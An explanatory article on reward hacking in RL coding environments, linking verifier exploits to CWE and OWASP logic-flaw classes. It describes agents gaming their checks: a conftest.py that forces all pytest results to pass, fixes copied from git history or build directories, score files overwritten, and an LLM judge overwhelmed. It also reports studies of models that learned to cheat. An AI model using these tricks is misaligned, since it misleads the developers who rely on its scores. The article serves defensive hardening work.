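# Hardening reinforcement learning environments against logic exploits using application security practice

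## How coding and tool-use environments award reward, and how agents exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have used the method heavily on mathematics and code, and increasingly on agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by running commands, editing files or operating other software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a growing market in reinforcement learning *environments*. An environment consists of the task, files, tools and scoring code that an agent interacts with during training or evaluation.

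The *verifier* is the part of the environment that determines whether an attempt earns reward. It may be a test suite, a comparison with a stored answer, or a second language model acting as judge. *Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing what the task's author intended, and an *exploit* is a specific way of doing so. Reward hacking is older than language models. In 2016, an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting bonus targets and never finished the race. In a coding environment, exploits tend to use faults that a security engineer would recognise, such as a secret left on disk or a check that relies on data the attacker controls. Practitioners of application security, which deals with such faults in ordinary software, have catalogued them for decades and have methods for finding them. Can that knowledge be used to predict an agent's exploits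 before training starts, and to prevent them?

### One task, from setup to reward

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a date-handling library that wrongly rejects 29 February. Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks, built by the developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In the format described in Harbor's *Task Structure*, this task would be a folder containing a written instruction, a recipe for a container (an isolated system in which the agent works), a test script and, optionally, a reference solution.

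**Setup.** The framework builds the container and puts the library in it before the agent starts. The agent can't change anything at this stage, but it can later read whatever the build leaves behind. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that builders of repair tasks usually pick an old bug report and its fix from a public project's history, clone the project, and return the copy to the commit before the fix. This does not delete the later commits from Git, the version-control system, so the repository may still contain the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, lists build logs, verifier outputs, compiled bytecode and caches as other possible leaks, which appear when builders compile the project with the reference fix already applied.

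After the agent receives the instruction, the model proposes a command, a surrounding program (the harness) runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops calling tools. The agent can read and change whatever its user account allows, which may be nearly everything in the container. Harbor lets the task's author run the agent and the verifier as different users, but this setting is optional, and the sample configuration enables internet access. The agent in the example could edit the date library, as intended. With enough privileges, it could also edit the Python installation or the test runner's settings, and with a network connection, it could download the library's next release and copy the fix.

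**Submission.** In the simplest design, the submission is the agent's whole container, left in place as it was when the agent stopped. Other designs submit only part of its contents. The pipeline in *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a production coding agent, extracts only the agent's code changes and applies them to a second, fresh container. Harbor (2026) added an option in May that passes only files listed by the task's author into a separate verifier sandbox. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) warns that too broad a list lets through tampered inputs or executable files along with the real output.

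**Scoring.** The tests run at this stage. For command-line tasks, *Train What You Deploy* describes a checker that is placed in the sandbox only after the agent has exited, so the agent cannot read it. However, the agent may already have left files that change the test results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. Before scoring, SWE-bench restores the test files it knows about but leaves other files in place, including any `conftest.py` the agent has created. The test runner, pytest, loads `conftest.py` automatically, and nine lines in that file are enough to change every test result to "passed".

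Harbor's test script writes a number, typically 1 or 0, to a file inside the container, which the framework then reads. An agent that can write to the same file, for example through a background process that keeps running after the tests end, could in principle set its own score. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), this single number, given at the end, is the whole reward for an attempt that may have taken dozens of steps. *LEGO-RL* states that the learning signal is "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

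### Trust boundaries and wrong verdicts

The `conftest.py` exploit works because the score depends on test output from a container that the agent's patch can alter. Security engineers would say that it crosses a *trust boundary*, which in an environment is the line between what the agent can change and what the scoring relies on. The components that must work correctly for the score to mean anything form the *trusted base*. Designers can make that base small. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained in groups of agents with a shared root shell, trusts the kernel that confines the sandbox, the server that runs the environment and some platform services, all outside the agents' reach. It trusts nothing inside the sandbox, down to the ordinary search tools, since an agent could replace them with versions that hide its changes. (*BenchShield* (2026) goes further and turns the path from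 task to score into a formal model.)

A sound boundary still does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the tests themselves may be weak. Let A = 1 when the verifier accepts an attempt, and T = 1 when the attempt is truly correct, in the sense that the agent did what the author wanted. A *false rejection* is A = 0 with T = 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the example of a checker that expects "1/2" and refuses "0.5". A *false acceptance* is A = 1 with T = 0, and this is the dangerous case. A false rejection wastes a good attempt, whereas a false acceptance pays for a bad one. (Much of the literature uses "false negative" and "false positive" for the same errors.)

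Some false acceptances are honest mistakes that thin tests fail to catch, rather than deliberate exploits. T also depends on what the author intended. If the agent copies the published fix for the date library, the code is right, but an author who wanted the agent to work out the repair from the bug report would still set T to 0.

### How training turns a flaw into a habit

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

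advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The reward in the formula is A, and T does not appear in it.

If a group of 100 attempts at the date-library task contains 10 honest successes and 5 exploits that pass, the mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Real groups are smaller, often 8 or 16 attempts.

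| Attempts | Number | A | T | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 10 | 1 | 1 | +2.38 |
| Exploits that pass | 5 | 1 | 0 | +2.38 |
| Rejected attempts | 85 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |

Training reinforces the exploits as strongly as the honest work, and a third of the rewarded attempts are exploits. If training raises the acceptance rate from 15% to 90% and the mix of accepted attempts stays the same, honest successes rise from 10 to 60 per hundred attempts and exploits rise from 5 to 30. Exploits then account for 25 of the 75 points by which the score has risen.

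Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that this mix stays exactly constant under an idealised form of training that penalises drift from the starting model. Ordinary training can shift the mix in either direction because all tasks update the same network. A given wrong answer becomes more likely with each task that accepts it and less likely with each task that rejects it. They tested this on a very small model doing 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with a wide spread between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

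Coding agents' tasks are very different from multiplication tables, so the mechanism may not carry over. If it does, flaws in shared scoring code are the most worrying, because a trick that rewrites test results earns reward on every task in the suite, while a missing test case can be exploited on only one. The mechanism would also help explain a reassuring result in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), where small code models were trained against a standard test suite with known gaps. The wrong programs that passed differed from task to task, and their share of the reward did not grow over 400 training steps.

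Reward can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, so a model must either find an exploit by chance during reinforcement learning or have learned it beforehand. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to the file that checked the answer. Two of the eight models that they trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two models that had not cheated before began to do so within about 100 steps, and at their peak cheated on 80 to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat. The models that did cheat also cheated on coding benchmarks on which they had not trained. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cites work at Anthropic in which cheating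 spread to sabotage-like behaviour.

Evidence from the largest models is more circumstantial. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The one trained mainly on examples used exploits in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%, but their later training also differed in other ways. Gui gave current coding models 20 hard repair tasks after removing every copy of the answer, and nearly all the models still searched for one. Gui attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments that exposed answers. That seems likely, but Gui did not observe the training, and human programmers also search a project's history.

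A developer cannot tell from the reward curve whether an agent is exploiting the verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a record of prompts, responses and verdicts looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. They also show that exploits can be self-reinforcing, because their influence on each update increases with their share of the accepted attempts. Finding out whether accepted responses are wrong requires knowledge from outside the verifier, which a developer can get, for example, by auditing a sample of them.

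### Benchmarks and training environments

An exploit in a benchmark produces a misleading score but leaves the model unchanged. In training, the score is used to update the model, which then uses the exploit more often in the next round. Training also involves far more attempts. The *MiMo-V2.6* run used batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per batch. An exploit that an agent tries once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in a single pass through a 500-task benchmark, but it would appear about 25 times in one such batch.

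Most public evidence on exploits nevertheless comes from benchmarks, because companies keep their training environments private. This evidence is relevant to training because benchmarks and training environments share a lot of machinery. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, Terminal-Bench's developers were "surprised to see it used" for reinforcement learning and built Harbor partly in response. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* documents how to load a folder of Harbor tasks into a GRPO trainer, which uses the verifier's score as its reward. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated demand for reinforcement learning environments at perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. The coding tasks Barber and Denain describe resemble those of SWE-bench.

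At least one benchmark's verifier failed as soon as it was used as a reward function. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests tool use in a simulated world that changes while the agent works, reports that an agent trained against its verifier learned to fill its write actions with strings of increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and led it to approve wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

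Benchmark audits provide limited evidence about what happens in training. Auditors who construct an exploit show that a model could get unearned reward, but whether a model in training will find the exploit depends on the model and on how hard it is to earn the reward legitimately. In a survey covering work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for agents but no controlled studies of training against those verifiers.

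Zhang made the connection directly for simpler coding tasks, training on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set of about a hundred. The count predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Rewarding wrong programs did not necessarily do much harm, though. On new problems, the model trained on the original tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the one trained on the larger set.

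## How application security classifies and tests for logic flaws

Suppose a web shop handles an order in four steps. The customer fills a cart, enters an address, pays, and requests delivery. Each step is a separate request from the customer's browser to the shop's server. The delivery button appears only after payment, so the programmer assumed that anyone who requested delivery had paid. But a browser can send any request at any time, even if the page shows no button for it. A customer who requests delivery right after entering an address gets the goods without paying.

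The shop has a *logic flaw*, a fault that lets someone misuse a program through operations it permits. It could also have a memory bug or an injection bug. An example of a memory bug is a server that reserves room for a 200-character address but accepts 5,000 characters, which overwrite whatever lies next in memory. An example of an injection bug is a server that pastes the customer's surname into a database command, so that the database runs any command entered as part of the surname. These two bugs would be faults in any program. An automatic tester can find them without information about how a shop should work, because the server crashes or the database executes text that came from a form.

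The free delivery gives a tester no such sign. Each request is well formed, the customer has logged in, and the server replies with its usual thank-you page. The delivery is wrong only under the rule that payment comes first, which the server's code does not contain. A wholesaler that delivers on account and invoices at the end of the month could run the same code without any flaw. MITRE's *CWE Grouping*, an entry on business logic errors in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that people need to know the business and its rules to tell such a weakness from legitimate behaviour. Automatic code analysis may miss the weakness because the operations involved produce no clear errors.

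A verifier has the same problem as the shop, except that it gives out reward instead of goods. When the `conftest.py` exploit succeeds on SWE-bench, nothing crashes, and the run looks like one with an excellent patch.

### What the catalogues are for

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a numbered list of types of mistake. A related list, CVE, records individual vulnerabilities in particular products. Analysts label each vulnerability they report with the CWE number of the underlying mistake, so that others can count how often the mistake recurs and look up how to prevent it. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses.

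CWE-840, "Business Logic Errors", is a grouping of weaknesses (called a "category" before CWE version 5.0), not a weakness itself. MITRE prohibits analysts from labelling a vulnerability with CWE-840. They should instead identify the mistake that caused the logic error and use the CWE number for that mistake.

The CWE category for business logic errors (CWE-840) has eight members. Four concern ownership or access: Unverified Ownership (CWE-283), Incorrect Ownership Assignment (CWE-708), Weak Password Recovery Mechanism for Forgotten Password (CWE-640), and Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key (CWE-639), as when a customer changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order. Two concern resources, which a program may allocate without limit (CWE-770) or release too early (CWE-826). The last two concern how often or in what order actions occur. Improper Enforcement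 of a Single, Unique Action (CWE-837) covers errors such as accepting one voucher twice, and Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow (CWE-841) covers steps performed out of sequence. The list is short and rather mixed, and MITRE acknowledges that CWE represents flaws in processes and sequences less well than flaws in input validation or memory management. Practitioners also disagree about whether logic flaws are a distinct kind of problem or variations on familiar ones.

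The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), another non-profit, publishes documents for people who test or build applications. Version 4 of its testing guide, now archived, tells a tester what to try. The relevant chapter, OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, sets out nine kinds of test. They cover:

- unvalidated data that slips in at a hand-off between components
- forged requests
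- tampering with data or logs
- timing
- using a function more often than the rules allow
- skipping or reordering steps
- general misuse
- files of an unexpected type
- malicious files

In one of the chapter's examples, a customer starts a purchase linked to a loyalty account, waits for the points to arrive and then cancels. The question is whether the customer keeps the points.

OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a list of requirements against which a developer or buyer can check a finished application. *11.1 Business Logic Security Requirements* (van der Linden, 2019) reproduces the headings of the business logic chapter from version 4. An application should process a workflow only when the same user performs its steps in sequence and in a realistic human time. It should also limit specific actions, have controls against automation, and set business limits or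 validate against them. An environment could adopt the rules on sequence and limits with little change. The rules on human timing and automation fit less well because they are meant to keep bots out, and all of an environment's users are bots.

The newest of these documents is OWASP's Business Logic Abuse Top 10. SecurityBrief UK's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025) reports that the list's contributors wanted a common vocabulary that did not depend on any particular technology. One contributor, an engineer at a financial institution, pointed out that the payment card industry's security standard requires firms to prevent business logic abuse but does not explain how. The other two contributors named in the article work for Wallarm, which sells protection against such attacks.

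The names for logic flaws have not settled. The June 2025 list had classes such as "Sequential State Bypass", "Transition Validation Flaws" and "Data Oracle Exposure". Wallarm later presented the list with different names and an altered set of classes. In that version, "shipping before payment" is an example of "Object State Manipulations", and skipping an approval is an example of "Missing Transition Validation". The free delivery could therefore have three or four names, depending on the document and its date. CWE numbers are more stable labels because they stay the same when MITRE rewords a title.

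All these catalogues address ordinary software, although researchers have since drawn up a list of flaws for agent benchmarks.

### Nine classes of weakness

Nine CWE entries help describe what goes wrong in environments. In the table, an entry counts as a logic flaw if recognising it requires knowing the shop's own rules. This is a matter of judgement, and borderline entries could be classified either way.

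| CWE number and MITRE's name | The mistake | In the web shop | Logic flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 841, Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow | The program does not make the user perform the required steps in order | Goods go out though nobody paid | Yes |
| 807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision | A protective check depends on a value the user can change | The server reads "paid = yes" from a file in the customer's browser | Usually |
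| 636, Not Failing Securely | An error puts the program into a less secure state than necessary | The payment service does not answer, and the shop treats the order as paid | Usually |
| 367, Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition | Something changes between the check and the use | The customer adds an item after the shop has checked the total and before it packs the parcel | Sometimes |
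| 200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor | The program reveals information to someone without permission to see it | The page's source code contains next week's voucher codes | Sometimes |
| 441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary | The program passes on a request so that it appears to be the sender | The warehouse obeys a customer's request because it arrived from the shop's server | Sometimes |
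| 501, Trust Boundary Violation | Trusted and untrusted data share one structure | One record holds the catalogue price and a discount the customer typed in | No, but it invites them |
| 502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data | The program rebuilds objects from data without making sure they are valid | A saved cart runs commands when the server loads it | No |
| 918, Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) | The server fetches a web address without making sure where it leads | A customer gives an internal administration page as the address of a profile picture | Rarely |

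Only one of the nine, CWE-841, belongs to MITRE's CWE-840 category. OWASP's 2025 list is broader, with one class for race conditions and another for information leaked through a system's behaviour.

MITRE's *CWE-841* covers programs that fail to enforce a workflow, meaning the order in which users must take steps. In its code example, users of a file server are supposed to log in before doing anything else. The programmer checks for a login before sending a file but forgets to check before listing a directory, so a stranger can list every directory on the machine. The entry also covers steps that a user interrupts or performs too late. It excludes programs that carry out their own actions in the wrong order, which belong under CWE-696.

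**Untrusted input.** MITRE's *CWE-807* describes a medical records page that skips the password check if a cookie called "authenticated" is set to 1. The program sets that cookie after a successful login, but users can also set it themselves because it is stored in their browser. The `conftest.py` exploit fits this class well, with the test output in place of the cookie.

That exploit falls outside CWE-501, "Trust Boundary Violation," which MITRE defines more narrowly than the phrase suggests. *CWE-501* covers only the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in the same structure or message, which makes it easy for a programmer to trust the wrong part later. A results folder that the agent and the test runner both write to would qualify. GitHub's code-scanning rule *Trust boundary violation* cites CWE-501 but applies the term more broadly, to any value that passes from a less trusted context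 to a more trusted one.

MITRE's *CWE-636* was called "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')" until October 2026, and "Failing Open" is now an alternate term. MITRE attributes the weakness to designers who want a product to keep working after a fault to reduce support costs. The equivalent in a reinforcement learning environment would be a verifier that awards full marks when the test run crashes.

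MITRE's *CWE-367* covers programs that check a resource and then use it after it may have changed. In one example, a program running with administrator rights on behalf of ordinary users checks whether the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a forbidden one, and the program writes to that instead. MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check so that it can't change before it is used. A background process that overwrote Harbor's score file would exploit a similar gap.

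**Information exposure.** For a reference fix that stays in a repository's history, CWE-538, Insertion of Sensitive Information into Externally-Accessible File or Directory, might be a better label than the more obvious CWE-200. MITRE's *CWE-200* discourages analysts from using the CWE-200 label because more than 400 kinds of weakness can cause a loss of confidentiality, and MITRE wants the label to identify the cause. With CWE-538, an environment's builder learns not only that the answer leaked but also to look at how the container was put together.

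**Unsafe deserialisation.** Programs often save an object from memory as a string of bytes and rebuild it later. Python programs usually do this with pickle, which lets the saved data specify how to rebuild the object. MITRE's *CWE-502* shows how an attacker can use that feature to start a command shell. A verifier that loads an agent's answer with pickle could let the agent run code inside the verifier. This is not a logic flaw, because it would be dangerous whatever the task. A builder can remove it by accepting only plain data formats.

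**Confused deputy and request forgery.** *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* (CWE-441), as listed in MITRE's D3FEND knowledge base, describes a program that forwards a request without preserving who first made it. The recipient acts on the request because it comes from a trusted program. Server-side request forgery is a special case in which a web server forwards a request for a web address. GCVE's *CWE 918*, a copy of MITRE's data, lists it as a child of CWE-441. In a reinforcement learning environment, the deputy might be a download tool that runs outside the sandbox and has network access that the agent lacks.

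MITRE also rates how well different methods detect some of these weaknesses. It rates automated code analysis "high" for CWE-367, CWE-501 and CWE-502, which tend to leave recognisable patterns in the code. For CWE-807, it rates automated source code analysis as partial and manual review as high. Its support for automated analysis is weakest for CWE-841, the only entry that is unambiguously a logic flaw. There it gives no rating and notes that automated analysis finds "some instances". MITRE gives no detection rates to support its ratings, so they are a rough guide at best, and GitHub describes the precision of its own CWE-501 rule as only medium.

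### Modelling the workflow

A *state-machine model* describes a process as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. A tester could model the shop with four states (Cart, Addressed, Paid and Sent) and three requests (address, pay and deliver). Formally, the model is a function that takes a state and a request and returns either a new state or a refusal. It fits in a small table:

| State | address | pay | deliver |
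|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | go to Addressed | refuse | refuse |
| Addressed | stay in Addressed | go to Paid | refuse |
| Paid | refuse | refuse | go to Sent |
| Sent | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The shop should accept the request in four of the 12 cells and refuse it in the other eight. To test the real shop, the tester brings an order into each state by the legitimate route, sends each of the three requests, and compares the result with the table. The flawed shop differs from the table in one cell, where a delivery request in the Addressed state moves the order to Sent.

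Filling in the table is useful even before testing, because the designer has to decide what should happen in each cell, including cases they might miss if they thought only about the normal route through the shop. For example, a customer might change the address after paying. If the price included domestic postage and the shop accepts a new address overseas, it loses money. A customer might also send a second delivery request after the first. If the shop posts a second parcel, it has the CWE-837 weakness, which is failing to enforce that an action happens only once.

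MITRE's advice on untrusted input amounts to building this table into the server. The system should track its own state, define the legitimate transitions, and let users change the state only through them. State information should stay on the server. If some of it must go to the user and back, the server should attach a cryptographic code that reveals tampering.

Tests built from a model can only reveal flaws in what the model represents. The four states above do not record what is in the cart. If the shop lets a customer add a television after paying for a cable, the order remains in the Paid state and all 12 tests pass. To catch this, the tester would need to add the amount paid and the amount due to the model, with a rule that an order can be sent only if the amount paid covers the amount due. The tester has to think of each such addition, and each one makes the model bigger.

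Often nobody has written a model down, or the tester suspects that the program does not follow it. In that case the tester can infer a model from the program's behaviour:

1. A learning program sends short sequences of requests, resetting the target before each one, and records the replies.
2. It assigns two sequences to the same state if the target reacts identically to everything that the learner sends afterwards.
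3. From these groups it draws a provisional state machine and predicts the replies to longer sequences.
4. When a prediction fails, it splits a state and repeats the process. When it can find no more failures, it stops.

The result shows what the program does, including its flaws. A learner applied to the flawed shop would draw an arrow from Addressed straight to Sent, and only someone who knew the rule would see that the arrow should not be there. The learner may also miss behaviour that appears only after a long sequence of requests, or only in response to a request the tester did not supply.

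### Workflow fuzzing

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzers alter the contents of a single input, such as an image file. *Workflow fuzzing* reorders, repeats, omits or corrupts the steps of a process. The following example applies it to the shop.

1. The tester records a legitimate session, including the data that each step passes to the next, such as an order number or a payment receipt.
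2. The fuzzer generates variants of the session. A three-step session has three variants with one step missing, three with one step repeated, and five with the steps in a different order. Others use a changed price or a receipt from another order.
3. The fuzzer resets the shop and plays back each variant, replacing old order numbers with fresh ones as it goes. Otherwise the shop would reject most variants simply because the numbers had expired.
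4. A rule known as an *oracle* decides whether each run went wrong.

Leaving out the payment step is enough to expose the shop's flaw if the oracle compares deliveries with payments. If the flawed shop also accepts late payments, another variant could send the requests in the sequence address, deliver, pay. The goods would be both paid for and sent by the end of the run, so an oracle that checks only the final state would miss the flaw, even though a thief could have stopped after the second request. The oracle must check the order of events to catch the flaw in this variant.

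The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with length. With 20 kinds of request, there are 3.2 million sequences of five, which would take 37 days to run at one per second. Practical fuzzers therefore skip sequences that cannot work, or concentrate on changes that have exposed flaws elsewhere.

### Results on web shops, protocols and cloud services

Real shops have had flaws much like the invented one. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Rui Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examines shops that take payment through an outside service such as PayPal or Amazon Payments. The customer's browser carries messages between the shop and the payment service, and both must agree on who paid whom, how much and for which order. The paper reports serious logic flaws in widely used shop software (NopCommerce and Interspire), in large online stores including Buy.com, and in Amazon Payments itself. Customers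 could set their own price, pay for one order and receive others free, or avoid paying altogether. In one attack, customers paid their own seller account, and the shop accepted the genuine payment notice without checking who had received the money.

Much of that work depended on experts studying the exchanges between the parties. Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014), in *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, automated more of it. Their tool needed no source code, only a few recordings of people using a shop. From these it worked out which steps normally followed which and which values passed between them, then generated tests from common attack patterns, such as skipping a step or repeating one that should happen once. On seven e-commerce applications, it led them to ten severe, previously unreported vulnerabilities. Such a tool learns about a workflow only from the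 recordings, so it cannot test a refund process that no recorded customer used.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides exchange messages in a fixed order. In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) used model learning to infer a state machine for each of several widely used TLS implementations. They inspected the diagrams for paths that should not exist and found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's standard TLS library. The Java library would accept a handshake in which one side left out the message announcing the switch to encryption, and the two sides then exchanged their data unencrypted. As in the free delivery example, the program failed to enforce a required step, in this case encryption.

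De Ruiter and Poll obtained the diagrams almost automatically, but had to check by hand whether an unexpected path was exploitable. They argued for removing all such paths from security protocols, whether or not they were exploitable. This policy is reasonable for TLS, which has a published standard and little need for flexibility. It would be harder to apply to a coding task, where an agent may legitimately run the tests before editing anything, edit files in any order, or start again halfway through.

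*RESTler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) describes a fuzzer for cloud services, which have far more kinds of request than a TLS handshake. The fuzzer reads a service's published interface and infers which requests depend on others. For example, a request to delete a file needs the identifier returned by the request that created it. The fuzzer extends request sequences that have already worked and learns to avoid combinations that the service refuses. It found 28 bugs in GitLab, a code-hosting service, and several in each of the Microsoft cloud services it was tested on.

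RESTler's basic oracle was the error code a server returns after an internal failure, so it would have missed the free delivery, which ends with a success message. *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs* (2020), by the same three researchers, addressed part of this problem by adding rules that should hold for almost any service. For example, nobody can use a deleted resource, and users cannot access each other's resources. Such rules let testers detect some logic flaws without studying each application, but "payment before delivery" is too specific to be one of them.

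These results show that automatic methods can find logic flaws that had survived in heavily used software. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many logic flaws GitLab or the seven shops contained. The ten or 28 flaws found could be most of them or a small fraction.

### How much of the work is still manual

OWASP's archived guide states that automating business logic abuse cases is impossible and that the work "remains a manual art relying on the skills of the tester". It adds that its list of examples is not complete, because every application has its own process and rules. CWE-840 says only that business logic errors "can be difficult to find automatically".

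The stronger claim was already doubtful when OWASP made it. *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon et al., 2010), which is on the guide's own reading list, describes a tool that automated some of this work. The tool monitored a web application in normal use and recorded conditions that always held, for instance that the user was an administrator whenever a certain page ran. It then searched the code for paths that did not enforce those conditions, and it found previously unknown flaws in real applications. However, a condition could hold by coincidence, so the tool needed ways to infer which ones the programmer had intended.

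MITRE's milder statement remains in version 5.0, but that is little evidence about current AI. The October 2026 revision changed the entry's type and mapping notes, and the entry's discussion of research gaps still describes logic flaws as under-studied. Wallarm advertises protection for every class in the 2025 list but gives no detection rates.

AI-driven testing has made clear progress on flaws that a machine can confirm. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems combining language models with conventional tools found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source C and Java projects. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered a detector for memory errors, injected commands or similar faults. Logic flaws lack this kind of oracle, so the results do not settle whether AI can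 find them.

AI is likely to help with logic flaws too. Earlier tools had to infer the intended rules from recordings or code. A language model can also read the shop's terms of sale, documentation and code comments, propose that payment must come before delivery, write a test that omits the payment, and run it. OWASP's guide reserved these tasks for a creative human tester, so the claim that they cannot be automated is out of date.

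Deciding whether the proposed rule is the right one is harder to automate. Neither a model nor a human tester can tell from the server's code alone whether it serves a shop that takes payment before delivery or a wholesaler that delivers on account. OWASP advises testers who are unsure to ask the business which operations the application should allow. For an environment, testers would ask the task's author, who may never have decided whether downloading the next release of the date library counts as solving the task.

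## Repository repair tasks: leaked fixes and altered tests

Many coding environments reuse old bugs from public projects. Each bug comes with a real user's description of the problem and tests for the repair, which would take a lot of work to write from scratch. It also comes with a published fix, which the builder has to keep away from the agent. SWE-bench failed to do this, and it also had the `conftest.py` flaw, which let an agent change its own test results.

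### Why the fix stays within reach

A repair task needs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that behaviour that already worked still works. To check a task, the builder runs both groups with and without the reference fix. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's developers required stable results over eight reruns. To run these checks, the builder has to install the fix somewhere before the agent starts, which is how the fix ends up in build logs and caches.

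Git makes the fix hard to remove. It stores every version of a project as a set of objects, and a branch is a named pointer to one of them. As Gui explains, moving or deleting a pointer never deletes an object. Commits made after the starting point therefore stay in storage until Git's clean-up routine deletes them. By default, the routine keeps recent objects and any still listed in Git's log of past pointer positions. A fresh clone also keeps pointers to the original project's branches, so `git log --all` may list the fix.

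### The history leak in SWE-bench

SWE-bench's developers had written code to hide later commits and believed it was enough. In 2025, users of the benchmark noticed agents reading those commits anyway. One model that benefited was IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4%. Wang and colleagues write that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fix. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that covered the same group's work, reports that the model did this in 24.4% of all its attempts and gives a corrected score of 76.2%.

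The corrected score suggests that copying inflated the original score less than its frequency would imply. The score dropped by 5.2 points, but it would have dropped by about 20 if a quarter of the correct answers had depended on copying. The model could probably have repaired most of those bugs without help, or sometimes read the log without using what it found. Copying is still a problem in training, which reinforces it even on bugs that the model could have repaired itself.

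Estimates of how often agents retrieve fixes vary widely. In 2025, CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation logs with a tool based on a language model, and people then confirmed each successful case. The logs covered 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had validated. Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes opened later commits, but never the one with the fix. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks by reading a newer version of the library, which it could reach because CAISI had left the internet connected for installing packages. CAISI estimates that such successes make up at least 0.1% of its logs for this benchmark.

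Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a far higher rate from an audit at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent examined attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (731 attempts, according to MIRI's 2026 report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*), and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful repairs. The benchmarks and detection methods differ too much for the gap between 0.1% and 63% to measure a trend. Jain also reports that scores dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access. The drop is stronger evidence because it does not depend on an auditor's judgement, although restricting internet access may also have hindered some legitimate repairs.

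### The same leaks during training

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 27 billion parameters on a mixture of repair, feature-writing, terminal and office tasks. In training and evaluation, the models obtained reference code in three ways. On a repair task for the web framework Django, a model printed the fix with `git show`. On a feature-writing task, a model copied the missing code from `build/lib`, where Python's packaging tools leave a copy of the project. On another feature-writing task, a model found the code in a parallel source directory.

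In one early run, 12.3% of all attempts at the feature-writing tasks used leaked code, as did 42.8% of rewarded attempts. An attempt with leaked code was therefore about five times as likely to earn reward as one without. An algorithm that compares attempts at the same task would push a model strongly towards looking for leaks. Zhang and colleagues then removed the revealing history, build products, installed copies and parallel directories, and isolated and restored the test files.

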